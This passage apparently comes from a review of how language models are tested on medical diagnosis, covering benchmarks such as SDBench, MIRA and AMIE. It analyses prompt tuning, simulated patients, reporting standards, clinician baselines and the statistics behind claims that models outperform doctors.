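Smaller studies have compared the answers themselves across repeated runs. *Preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.3 in selected PET/CT clinical scenarios* repeated 39 tasks three times and found substantial inconsistencies in three tasks for DeepSeek-R1 and two for GPT-5.3. In *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, which tested models on electrocardiograms, the most accurate model gave the least consistent answers between runs, while the least accurate model was the most consistent. A study therefore needs to measure accuracy and consistency separately.

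### One model, three scores

Researchers can also build a program that calls the model many times and combines the results. In a 2025 preprint, Nori and colleagues reported the results below for o3 in three such setups on the 304 cases of SDBench.

| Setup | Accuracy | Cases solved | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 78.6% | 239 | $7,850 |
| One simulated panel | 81.9% | 249 | $4,735 |
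| Several panels combined | 85.5% | 260 | $7,184 |

The minimal prompt tells the model to order tests and ask questions until it can diagnose, and explains the format. In the panel, o3 plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of hypotheses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to poor-value tests and one checks the work. In the most accurate setup, several panels work independently and another panel picks the final answer.

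In one case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. With the minimal prompt, o3 fixed on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitizer first and got the diagnosis right for $795.

For o3, the single panel's gain of ten cases was not statistically significant, so its clearer benefit was the lower cost. The gain of 21 cases from combining panels was significant, but combining runs can raise accuracy without debate, as it does for model A. A fair control would run o3 with the minimal prompt the same number of times and let it choose among its own answers. Bokov and colleagues cite work outside medicine suggesting that debate between models has a much smaller advantage over repeated sampling than over a single answer.

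The 85.5% is the accuracy of the whole system, of which o3 is one part. A hospital that buys access to o3 alone and types in a question should not expect that accuracy, and the 78.6% is not a fair measure of the full system. The panel raised accuracy by 11 points on average across models and helped weaker ones most, so the gaps between models under a minimal prompt are larger than the gaps between systems built on them.

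### Which cases to tune prompts on

Researchers should tune the prompt when they want to measure the best a model can do, because a poor prompt can hide an ability. If they want to measure what users will get, they should use prompts like the users' own, since lay people describe symptoms in their own words and doctors may prompt less well than researchers. When researchers compare two models, they should do the same amount of tuning for each, because a single shared prompt may suit one model better, especially if they developed it on that model.

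Tuning a prompt on the test cases inflates its score. Suppose researchers try 20 prompts on 100 cases and all 20 have a true accuracy of 75%. If chance affected each score independently, the best prompt would score about 83%, and reporting only that score would overstate accuracy by about eight points. The real inflation is usually smaller because every prompt is tested on the same cases, some of which are easy for all of them.

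The remedy is to tune the prompt on one set of cases, fix it, and then test it once on another set. Nori and colleagues, who developed their panel mainly with GPT-4.1, used SDBench's 56 held-out cases for this. The table's figures also include the 248 cases available during development, but the panel's advantage held on the 56 held-out cases too, so tuning to the test cases is unlikely to explain it.

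### What a study has to report

Versions and settings can change results as much as prompts do. In the study by Feng and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B was right in 70.2% of the cases it answered, and its successor of the same size, Qwen3.8-27B, in 72.9%. Switching on extended reasoning had a far larger effect on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose accuracy fell from 70.5% to 28.5% because it nearly always committed to a diagnosis before it had enough findings. But more reasoning had helped GPT-5 on complete NEJM cases, so a reader can't guess the effect of an unreported setting.

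*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) contains a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems. The table compares its main requirements on prompts and runs with what Bazoge and colleagues report in their language study.

| Detail | What TRIPOD-LLM asks for | What Bazoge and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | How researchers designed and chose it, and on what data | The full template, the same for all models |
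| Version | Name, version and last date of training | Model names, such as GPT-4-Turbo |
| Date | When they ran the model, if it is closed-source | For example, July 29, 2025, for o3 |
| Settings | Seed, temperature, maximum length and penalties, as relevant | Default settings |
| Number of runs | No explicit requirement | One per vignette and language |

The checklist covers the consistency of outputs, but no item requires the number of runs or the full text of the prompt. Readers need the prompt to know whether the model had to give one diagnosis or ten, and the number of runs to judge whether a two-point lead might disappear on a second attempt. Reporting "default settings" is also less informative than it looks, because a developer can change the defaults.

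Many studies do not meet even the existing items. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a review of eight studies, found that none reported its prompts in full and only one referred to TRIPOD-LLM, though some of the eight may predate the guideline. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the checklist to 23 studies of kidney medicine and found that they often left out details of the model and the prompts.

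## Cases in which the model must ask for information

Most of the tests described so far would include the breathless man's wrist operations in the text. In a consulting room, they come up only if his doctor asks. A model that reads the complete file never has to decide which questions to ask, which test to order next, or when to stop.

The value of a request can be estimated before anyone answers it. If H(D) is the entropy of the doctor's differential, and P(r) the probability of each possible reply r, the expected gain from a request is

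gain = H(D) − Σ P(r) H(D | r).

If her first four candidates each have a 25% probability, and 80% of patients with heart failure sleep on several pillows compared with 20% of patients with each of the other conditions, asking about pillows gains 0.21 bits of information on average. A blood test that is positive in 95% of patients with heart failure and 20% of the others gains 0.35 bits, but it costs money and takes time. A complete file already contains both results, so an evaluation that uses one can't measure how well the test-taker chooses between the question and the blood test.

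In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models in patient interaction tasks* (2025), Johri, Jeong and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when they have to ask the patient for information. Their method, CRAFT-MD, turned 2,000 cases, mostly exam-style questions, into conversations with a simulated patient. With answer options, GPT-4 was right in 82% of cases from the complete vignette and 63% after the conversation. Without options, the figures were 49% and 26%.

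GPT-4 collected the full relevant history in about 71% of the conversations. If it had been right in 82% of those and had guessed among four options in the rest, it would have scored about 65%, slightly more than it did. Some of the loss therefore probably came from findings that GPT-4 had obtained but used badly because they were scattered through a conversation. GPT-4 is an old model, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones.

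### An SDBench case, step by step

Nori and colleagues built SDBench from consecutive NEJM conferences from 2017 to 2025. One case opens with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat and swollen, bleeding tissue around a tonsil, which antimicrobial drugs have not cured. The test-taker, a person or a program, can then ask about the history and examination, order tests, or make its only attempt at a diagnosis.

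The gatekeeper runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and has access to the case, including the diagnosis. Under rules devised by physicians, it gives only findings that a doctor could obtain with the same request, and it doesn't interpret them. Orders must be specific, so it returns a result for a complete blood count but not for "blood work". It withholds any finding that identifies a disease by itself until the test-taker orders the exact test that would reveal it.

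For the breathless man, a question about past operations would reveal his wrist surgery, but a request for "everything relevant in his history" should be refused. The ultrasound report would describe thick heart walls without mentioning amyloidosis.

SDBench also adds up what the investigation would have cost. Any unbroken run of questions counts as one visit to a doctor, at $300, and ordering a test ends the visit. In this example the test prices are invented:

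| Action | Charge |
|---|---|
| Questions about sleep, swollen legs and past operations | $300 |
| Ultrasound of the heart | $1,500 |
| Question about relatives with heart disease | $300 |
| Scan for transthyretin amyloid | $1,200 |
| Total | $3,300 |

Asking about the relatives during the first visit would have saved $300. To price real test orders, a language model translates each request into billing codes and looks them up in a large US health system's 2023 price list. This worked for over 98% of requests, and a model estimated the remaining prices.

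The prices are the same for every test-taker, so they are suitable for comparisons. But they leave out pain, risk and waiting time, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. Fifty questions cost the same as one, so the charge does not discourage a test-taker from asking more questions than any patient would tolerate.

### Why "not available" is a clue

In pilot studies, many requests were for findings that the published case did not contain, and the gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available". Nori and colleagues noticed that this reply revealed which requests departed from the original doctors' workup, and that it discouraged other sensible lines of investigation.

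An invented example shows how strong the clue can be. Suppose that 95% of published amyloidosis cases report a certain blood test for abnormal antibody proteins, but only 10% of published cases of heart disease from high blood pressure do. The reply "not available" is then 18 times as probable for heart disease from high blood pressure as for amyloidosis (90% against 5%). If the two diseases were equally likely beforehand, that reply lowers the probability of amyloidosis from 50% to about 5% without any test result.

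The gatekeeper now invents a result that fits the rest of the case and doesn't mark it as invented. Nori and colleagues asked physicians to review 508 of its replies, which included both real and invented results. The physicians looked for leaked clues, results from tests that nobody had ordered, interpretations, and decisive findings that came too early. They flagged eight replies (1.6%) but decided after discussion that none had leaked the diagnosis.

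Finding no leaks in 508 replies is good evidence that obvious leaks are rare, but it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6% per reply. Doctors made about 14 requests per case, so up to 8% of cases could still contain a leak if leaks occur independently. That is too few to explain a large lead over doctors, who used the same gatekeeper. The audit also wasn't designed to establish whether the patient would really have had the invented results.

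### The results in *Science*

The *Science* version of October 2026 added 325 emergency department admissions to the 304 NEJM cases. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), Microsoft's system, the simulated panel of doctors, correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the NEJM cases and 80.3% of the emergency cases, while generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 36.1% and 46.8%.

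The system did no better on the emergency cases than on the NEJM cases, which is surprising because the NEJM chooses its cases for difficulty. The difference of 2.9 points has a margin of error of about 6, so the system may be equally accurate on both sets, but a large advantage on the emergency cases is unlikely. One possible reason is that patients admitted through an emergency department often have several problems, which makes it harder to match a single recorded diagnosis. Hospital records may also leave more for the gatekeeper to invent. Microsoft's project page for *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) describes the emergency cases as "closer in form to discharge summaries", so somebody who knew how the admission had ended had probably already organized the findings.

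In the 2025 preprint, models given a minimal prompt scored 30 to 50% if they ordered few tests, and models that spent $4,000 to $7,900 per case scored 70 to 79%. The extra tests may have improved the answers, or better models may simply order more tests. Comparing two settings of one system avoids this problem. The panel, running on o3, solved 79.9% of cases at about $2,400 each in a low-cost setting and 81.9% at $4,735 each with no limit on spending. Nearly doubling the spending solved only about six more of the 304 cases, so the choice of tests evidently mattered more than the number.

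The code is public, and anyone can run it on five synthetic cases. The NEJM cases require a license, and the hospital records require training and a data use agreement. Users configure the gatekeeper and the judge, so two published SDBench scores are comparable only if the configurations match.

### When models stop asking

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex blood cancer cases. Each case has three rounds: the first outpatient visit, the first week on the ward and long-term treatment planning. In every round the model requests one item at a time, then gives a diagnosis, a differential and a treatment plan, which a judge model scores.

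| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available data obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Average score | 58.0% | 55.1% | 51.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 68.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B the lowest, 40.2%. In the last round, several models made only one or two requests before committing to an answer, and did not look at genetic results that doctors need to choose a treatment. Newer models tended to score higher (the correlation between score and release date was 0.51), so the top score will probably be beaten soon.

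Models that obtained more of the available data also scored higher (correlation 0.69). Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is a failure to seek information rather than a lack of medical knowledge. As with SDBench's spending figures, the correlation can't establish this, because a model with more knowledge of leukemia will also be better at choosing which results to request. Giving each model the complete file as a second condition would separate the two explanations. A rise in scores to 90% would show that the main problem was requesting information, while a rise to only 70% would show that it was interpretation.

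The evidence on anchoring, the tendency to stay with a first impression, is also weaker than it looks. Of the 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully right in the third round. Of the 307 correct ones, 151 (49.2%) stayed correct. The first rate is only a third higher than the second, although the paper calls it nearly twice as high. The required answer also became more specific each round. A model that correctly answered "acute myeloid leukemia" at first might lose credit later for leaving out the genetic subtype, and most of the declines were of this kind. Such a model failed to use or request the later results, but it did not stay with a wrong disease.

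Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. Language models therefore do not inevitably stay with a first impression.

On a 10-point scale for clinical reasoning, 91% of the models' reasoning records reached the threshold for high quality, but average accuracy was only 56%. Models with higher reasoning scores did tend to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.56 across 17 models in the paper's results, although its abstract describes reasoning quality as unrelated to accuracy.

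### MIRA and its eight diseases

Ferber and colleagues (2026) placed a model inside a simulated hospital record system. Their program, MIRA, handled 574 emergency cases from the MIMIC records. It questioned a simulated patient, requested examination findings, ordered and interpreted tests, and planned treatment and admission. Nature Asia reports that more than 85,000 options were available to it. On the 311 cases that physicians also worked through, MIRA was right in 87.8% and the physicians in 78.1%.

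There were thousands of possible actions but only eight possible diagnoses, including appendicitis, pancreatitis, pneumonia, diverticulitis, an inflamed gallbladder, pancreatic cancer and a clot in the lungs. The journal published the referees' reports on an earlier draft of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the article about MIRA, and all three referees objected to the cases or the simulation. The researchers had removed patients whose diagnosis was ambiguous, and every remaining patient had needed admission, so the test, like a collection of case reports, cannot measure false alarms.

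It is less clear whether the closed set favored MIRA or the physicians. If MIRA's instructions did not list the diseases, it had to consider any diagnosis in every case, whereas a doctor who works through dozens of such cases will notice that the same few diseases keep returning, so the small set would have helped the doctors more. Either way, the 87.8% estimates how well MIRA distinguishes these eight diseases from one another, and it can't be compared with the 80.3% on SDBench, because SDBench allows any diagnosis.

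A second difficulty is that the simulated patient's answers had to match the history in the clinical notes. In MIMIC these are mainly discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, with the same hindsight as someone writing a case report. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, a later study that adapted MIRA's framework, the program playing the patient receives the main complaint, a summary of the history and any list of medicines, and must not add symptoms. One referee objected that questioning such a patient is closer to extracting information from a document than to the uncertain search that clinicians carry out. The objection is right about the history, but MIRA still had to choose its tests.

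According to the referees, the draft's record system also returned "N/A" for any test that the original doctors had not done, a clue that SDBench's designers removed from their benchmark. The physicians could get these clues too, but a program that orders many tests gets more of them. In the draft, MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood tests on record and the physicians requested 34.6%. A referee pointed out that the difference could reflect greater thoroughness or a lower threshold for testing.

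The format of the record system explains at least one of the draft's most striking results. MIRA matched 94.6% of patients' existing medicines, while the physicians matched 5.1%. MIRA had instructions to list every drug, but the physicians could write "continue home meds", which is normal practice and scored zero. Diagnosis doesn't have this problem, since MIRA and the physicians all had to name a disease.

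### People in the patient's place

Actors can play patients more realistically than a program that looks up answers. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) compared Google's AMIE with 20 primary care doctors on 159 scenarios. Trained actors consulted AMIE and a doctor by text chat in random order, without knowing which was which. AMIE's differentials were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 aspects of the consultation, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

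The researchers acknowledge that doctors rarely consult by text chat. Doctors can usually hear a patient's voice, see signs such as breathlessness, and express sympathy without typing it. Text chat is the format that best suits AMIE, which wrote longer replies.

This objection is stronger for the ratings of communication than for the diagnoses. When the researchers gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' consultations, its differentials were about as accurate as when it used its own consultations. The doctors had evidently got enough information through the chat, and AMIE's diagnostic lead came mainly from interpreting that information better. Typing may still have left the doctors less time to think. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that AMIE can take a history from a cooperative actor as well as a doctor can in the same chat window, but weak evidence about which would do better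 in a clinic.

Unlike actors, who learn a script and answer the questions they get, members of the public have to decide for themselves what to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name the possible conditions and choose the right level of care. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

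The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Some participants left out important details. Others did not adopt a correct suggestion from the model, so a model that asked better questions would have solved only part of the problem.

The participants weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might type more carefully. But the participants could read all the relevant facts in the scenario, whereas the breathless man doesn't know that his wrists matter. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more follow-up questions. The 60-point gap may not hold for other models, but it is a good reason not to use a model's score on complete cases to predict what the public will achieve with it.

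Bean, Payne and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated users. The simulated users did better than the real people, and their results varied less. A developer who had tested only with simulated users would have overestimated how well the product worked.

### What a simulation can replace

Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health unit, told Reuters that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary". SDBench removes the summary at the start, but the gatekeeper still answers in clinical language. If asked how the breathless man sleeps, it would presumably report three-pillow orthopnea, whereas the man himself blames his back for the three pillows until a doctor asks again. Nori and colleagues compare the gatekeeper's answers to information in a medical record. The simulation is a reasonable substitute for a product that will search records, but a poor one for a chatbot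 that will question patients.

A simulated case is more convincing as a test of which investigations a system orders and when it stops, because these decisions depend more on the findings than on how somebody phrases them.

Real patients get better or worse while doctors investigate, but most of these simulations leave that out. Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) included it in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, where a model managed four acute cases in training software that supplies text, sound and images in real time. The model stabilized the patients and solved complex cases. The study compared it with medical students, using more than 14,000 of their attempts. That is enough to estimate precisely how students do on these four cases, but not how they would do on others.

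Invented findings are harder to defend than simulated conversation, because they can change the evidence for a disease. Suppose a finding occurs in 60% of patients with amyloidosis and 20% of patients with similar diseases, a likelihood ratio of three. A gatekeeper that has access to the diagnosis and always invents a typical result would report the finding in every amyloidosis case, raising the ratio to five if the 20% rate stayed the same. The simulated patients would match textbook descriptions more closely than real patients do, and systems that request many unrecorded findings would benefit most. A gatekeeper that invents normal results whenever the correct result is unclear would instead hide evidence that a real test would have found.

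Researchers could measure this by deleting a known test result from each of several hundred cases, having the gatekeeper invent a replacement, and comparing it with the real one. They could also run the same cases twice with different invented results and count how many diagnoses change. If few do, the invented results have little effect on the score. One of MIRA's referees suggested a more laborious alternative, in which a clinician plays the record system and supplies plausible results, delays and shortages.

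Even with these checks, the patients would not be real. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), Alfonso Valencia describes MIRA and a newer version of AMIE as research developments, not systems in use in hospitals. Microsoft's next study is due to test how well its system can triage patients in the emergency waiting rooms of a Boston hospital.

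## Comparison with clinicians

Whether a model "outperforms doctors" depends on the clinician baseline, which is the performance of the doctors a study compares it with on the same task. A cardiologist who treats amyloidosis every month would probably recognize it in the breathless man's file from the wrist operations and the weak electrical signal. A general practitioner who last read about the disease in medical school, and who is on the thirtieth case of the evening without a textbook, might write only "heart failure". A model that answers "transthyretin amyloidosis" would then tie with the cardiologist and beat the general practitioner.

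### What researchers decide when they recruit doctors

The table shows how two studies of NEJM cases set up their baselines.

| Choice | Nori and colleagues (SDBench preprint) | McDuff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21 generalists in the US and UK, median 12 years of experience | 20 US internists, median 9 years of experience |
| Reference materials | None | None for the first list, then search or AMIE for the second |
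| Time | No limit, average 11.8 minutes per case | About 7 minutes for the second list |
| Interface | Text chat with the gatekeeper | Written case, answered with a list of 3 to 10 diagnoses |
| Information | The same opening and gatekeeper as the AI systems | More than the model had |

Doctors' effort is hard to standardize. The SDBench doctors could take as long as they liked, but Nori and colleagues also asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which rewards speed. The doctors did not learn whether their answers were right, and no patient's care depended on those answers. Doctors who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, either because the extra effort helped or because better doctors order more tests. But low spending can't be the main reason for their low scores, because Microsoft's system, in its low-cost setting, solved about 80% of the 304 cases while spending less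 than the doctors' average of $2,963 per case.

The AI systems also had a slightly different interface, which let them send several questions or test orders at once, while the doctors made one request at a time. When the researchers limited their system to one request at a time on the 56 held-out cases, its accuracy was 83.9%, the same as with batching. Batching therefore did not make the system more accurate, although typing requests one by one may still have tired the doctors.

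In the study by McDuff and colleagues, the doctors had more information than AMIE. They saw the images and tables from each case, while AMIE read only the text of the history. Better information therefore can't explain AMIE's lead, though it could explain a model's lead in a study that gives the model an ultrasound report and withholds it from the doctors.

### What reference materials add

In the SDBench preprint, the doctors solved 19.9% of the cases without reference materials. Nori and colleagues banned these materials to keep the doctors from finding the published solutions or seeing the AI-generated summaries that some search engines now show, which could hint at the diagnosis. Both reasons are sound, but the ban also removed textbooks and guidelines.

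The version in *Science* relaxed this rule. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors scored 36% on the NEJM cases with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. (Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, reports that doctors scored "between 22% and 36%", which sounds like a range across individuals, but these are the averages for the two conditions.)

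| Comparison | AI system | Doctors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, NEJM cases, no references | 79.9% | 19.9% | 4.0 |
| *Science*, NEJM cases, no references | 83.2% | 22% | 3.8 |
| *Science*, NEJM cases, with references | 83.2% | 36.1% | 2.3 |
| *Science*, emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% | 1.7 |

The system's accuracy barely changes from row to row. Its advantage falls from "four times as accurate" to "1.7 times" almost entirely because the doctors' accuracy rises.

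The difference between 19.9 and 36.1 can't be attributed to references alone, because other things changed between the two versions. The preprint's doctors saw only the 56 newest cases. ICT&health gives results for the enlarged benchmark but doesn't specify how many of its cases the doctors attempted or whether the original 21 doctors took part again. The system also changed. The preprint's main results used o3, while IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, names GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as the models that performed best in the new version. A safer comparison is within the *Science* version, where doctors scored about 14 points higher with references. That difference estimates the effect of references only if the doctors and cases in the two conditions were alike.

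Allowing online references also brings back the risk that led to the ban, which is that doctors may find the published case. If doctors solve 22% of cases unaided and find the published answer to a share q of the rest, they will score 22 + 78q percent. Finding the answers to just 18% of the cases they could not solve would therefore produce the whole gain from 22% to 36%. Even so, if references do no harm, generalists who use them without finding the published case should score between 22% and 36%, far below the system's 83%.

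The emergency cases are closer to what generalists see at work. The doctors scored about 11 points higher on them than on the NEJM cases, while the system scored 3 points lower, so the gap narrowed from 47 points to 34. Hard published cases probably exaggerate a model's lead over generalists, though the emergency cases had a different rule on references, which could also have affected the gap.

### 764 answers to 56 cases

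Each SDBench doctor in the preprint completed about 36 cases, which gave Nori and colleagues 764 answers. These carry much less information than answers to 764 different cases would. If one doctor misses a very obscure disease, the next probably will too, so the second answer adds little. Statisticians call this clustering, and a standard approximation for its effect is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

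where n is the number of answers, m the average number per case and ρ the correlation between two doctors' results on the same case. If ρ is 0, one doctor's success says nothing about another's. If it is 1, doctors all solve a case or all miss it.

Here m is 764/56, or 13.6. With an assumed ρ of 0.5,

764 / (1 + 12.6 × 0.5) ≈ 104.

The 764 answers then carry about as much information as 104 independent ones. The margin of error on the 19.9% grows from 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points, so the plausible range for similar doctors on similar cases is roughly 12 to 28%. The difference between the preprint's 19.9% and the 22% in *Science* could easily be due to chance.

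The ρ of 0.5 is only an illustration. At 0.2, the effective number would be about 216. Researchers can estimate ρ from the case-by-case results, but they should also allow for clustering by doctor, which this formula ignores. Some of the 21 doctors did much better than others (the best scored 41%), so the true margin of error may be wider.

Clustering also affects how a research team should spend its money. With ρ at 0.5:

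| Design | Answers | Cases | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preprint's baseline | 764 | 56 | 104 |
| Twice as many doctors | 1,528 | 56 | 108 |
| The same number of answers, spread over all 304 cases | 764 | 304 | 435 |

Spreading the existing work over more cases would quadruple the information, while doubling the number of doctors would add almost none. A wider margin of error does not undermine this study's main result, because 28% is still very far from 80%, but it would matter a great deal in a study that reports a five-point lead over doctors.

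### Generalists, specialists and teams

Press coverage of the *Science* version described the doctors fairly carefully. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) says the doctors "weren't specialists working together on difficult cases", and IT之家 adds that such cases normally go to specialists or multidisciplinary teams.

Nori and colleagues chose generalists because the NEJM cases cover so many fields that most would fall outside any one specialist's expertise. They give the example of a patient with an undiagnosed cancer. A primary care doctor's job is to form the first hypotheses and refer the patient to an oncologist, who orders the advanced tests and makes the diagnosis. In SDBench, the primary care doctor has to do both jobs, and a low score on the second doesn't show that the doctor does the first badly.

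The choice of clinicians for comparison can greatly affect how well a program appears to perform. In the 1982 test of INTERNIST-1, the program missed only slightly more diagnoses than the hospital's clinicians did, but more than twice as many as the expert discussants.

Nobody has tested a team of doctors on SDBench, but we can estimate a rough ceiling for a team of generalists. If each of three doctors has a 36% chance of solving a case, their results are independent, and the team always recognizes the right answer when one of them proposes it, the team would solve 74% of cases. If their results are correlated at 0.5, the figure falls to about 54% under a beta-binomial model, a standard way to account for varying case difficulty, and five doctors would reach only 61%. Generalists with similar training tend to miss the same diseases, but specialists from different fields would have different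 gaps in their knowledge, so a mixed team could do considerably better than these figures.

Microsoft's system also simulates a panel of five doctors, whereas each human worked alone. The panel is not the source of the system's lead, since o3 solved 78.6% of the preprint's cases without it.

The right baseline depends on what the system would replace. In a remote clinic with one general practitioner and no one to refer patients to, an individual generalist with reference books is a reasonable standard, and Nori and colleagues mention that their results could be useful in such settings. A teaching hospital that is considering asking a model before it asks a specialist needs evidence of how the model compares with the specialist, which SDBench does not provide.

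### Unaided, with search and with a model

McDuff and colleagues tested the same doctors with and without help. They paired 20 internists by experience and gave each pair about 30 of the 302 cases. Both doctors in a pair first wrote a differential for each case without help. Then one of them, chosen at random for each case, revised the list using search engines and other ordinary resources, and the other revised theirs using AMIE. Doctors with AMIE could also search, but did so in fewer than 5% of tasks.

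| | Right disease first | Right disease in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

Ordinary search closed more than 60% of the gap in correct first diagnoses between the unaided doctors and AMIE. A study that reported only the first and last rows would show a much larger difference than one that let doctors use their usual tools. Some doctors could have found the published case while searching, but search added the right disease to only 37 of the 302 lists, so finding the case can have added at most 12 percentage points.

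The paper gives a second figure for unaided top-ten accuracy, 36.1%, which has nothing to do with the identical figure in *Science*. The counts of changed lists explain it. With search, 37 lists gained the right disease and 12 lost it. With AMIE, 73 gained it and 11 lost it. Working backward from the final scores gives these starting points:

| Second attempt | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
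| With search | 109 cases (36.1%) | 134 (44.4%) | 8.3 points |
| With AMIE | 94 cases (31.1%) | 156 (51.7%) | 20.5 points |

The average of the two starting scores is 33.6%. By chance, the doctors who later used AMIE started five points lower than those who later used search. The seven-point difference between the final scores therefore probably understates how much more AMIE helped than search did, at least by this measure.

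By the stricter measure, AMIE helped very little more than search. The right disease came first in 25.2% of lists with AMIE and 24.3% with search. AMIE mostly added diagnoses lower down the lists, which averaged 6.4 diagnoses unaided, 6.9 with search and 7.6 with AMIE. The additions are useful to a doctor who will test for everything on the list, but they do not show that AMIE made doctors better at choosing between the candidates.

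McDuff and colleagues' results by specialty show that unfamiliar specialties don't explain AMIE's lead over the internists. The internists' unaided lists included the right disease in only 22.7% of the 33 pediatric cases and 34.6% of the 159 internal medicine cases. AMIE's lists included it in 61.6% of the internal medicine cases, a lead of 27 points, compared with 25.5 points across all cases. Internal medicine is itself a broad field, though, and a kidney specialist might do much better than these doctors on the kidney cases.

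### Why GPT-4 helped doctors so little

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a model scores higher than doctors, that doctors score higher when they have the model, and that a doctor with a model scores higher than the model alone. A randomized trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) tested all three with 50 generalist physicians and the six unpublished vignettes from 1994. Half of the physicians had access to GPT-4 and half had conventional resources. Brodeur and colleagues report the results:

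| | Completed cases | Median score | Middle half of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 119 | 74% | 63 to 84% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 125 | 76% | 66 to 87% |
| GPT-4 alone | 18 | 92% | 82 to 97% |

The scores are percentages of the points available on a rubric for diagnostic reasoning, so GPT-4's 92% is not the share of cases it diagnosed correctly. On this rubric, the trial supports the first claim, gives little support to the second and contradicts the third. Access to GPT-4 narrowed the 18-point gap between the doctors and the model by two points.

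The study could have missed a moderate benefit by chance. The spread of the scores implies a margin of error of about 4 points on the difference between the two groups of doctors, and more after accounting for each doctor having answered about five cases. A true gain of six points is possible, but a gain of 18 is very unlikely, so the doctors clearly didn't get the full benefit of GPT-4.

One possible reason is that the doctors asked GPT-4 the wrong questions. A researcher who tests GPT-4 alone gives it the whole case and a carefully worded instruction. A doctor may type a short question about one finding, as people do with a search engine, and get a correct answer that doesn't help. The AMIE study partly avoided this problem because its interface already contained the case text and suggested a first question asking for the ten most likely diagnoses. Doctors using AMIE scored halfway between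 doctors using search and AMIE alone. This fits the explanation, but the study also differed in its model, cases and scoring.

The doctors may also have seen the right answer and rejected it. In interviews, doctors who used AMIE said they stayed close to their first list. McDuff and colleagues note that their study design may have encouraged this by making doctors commit to a list before they got help. Some doctors also found that their follow-up questions could lead AMIE toward wrong conclusions. Because AMIE didn't make clear when it was unsure, they had trouble judging when to trust it, and may have rejected good suggestions along with bad ones.

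A third explanation is that the rubric gives points for writing out the reasoning behind a diagnosis. A model lists every supporting and opposing finding because doing so takes no effort. A busy doctor may recognize amyloidosis but write down only two reasons, losing points for five others that seemed too obvious to mention. Access to GPT-4 won't change that habit.

Another result in the paper by Brodeur and colleagues suggests that doctors are not simply bad at using language models. In an earlier experiment on managing patients, doctors with conventional resources had a median score of 34%, doctors with GPT-4 scored 41%, and GPT-4 alone scored 42%. The doctors with GPT-4 gained nearly all of the model's advantage, though it was small.

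Researchers could use the chat records to distinguish between the first two explanations. If the right disease appeared in GPT-4's replies but not in the doctor's answer, the doctor rejected it or overlooked it. If it never appeared, the problem was the doctor's question. Scoring the final diagnosis separately, as well as using the full rubric, would test the third explanation. Until researchers have done this, the trial is good evidence that doctors given a strong model don't automatically score as well as the model does, but it is weak evidence about the cause.

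On a vignette, the model works from findings that a doctor has already collected and written down, so the trial also does not show that a hospital would do better by removing the doctor.

### Doctors borrowed from an earlier study

Recruiting doctors is slow and expensive, so researchers often compare a new model with doctors from an older study. Medical researchers call these historical controls. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview the same six vignettes and compared its answers with the ones that Goh and colleagues had collected:

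| o1-preview compared with | Estimated difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 4.4 points | −19.0 to 27.7 |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 18.6 points | −2.0 to 39.3 |
| Physicians with conventional resources | 20.2 points | −0.4 to 40.9 |

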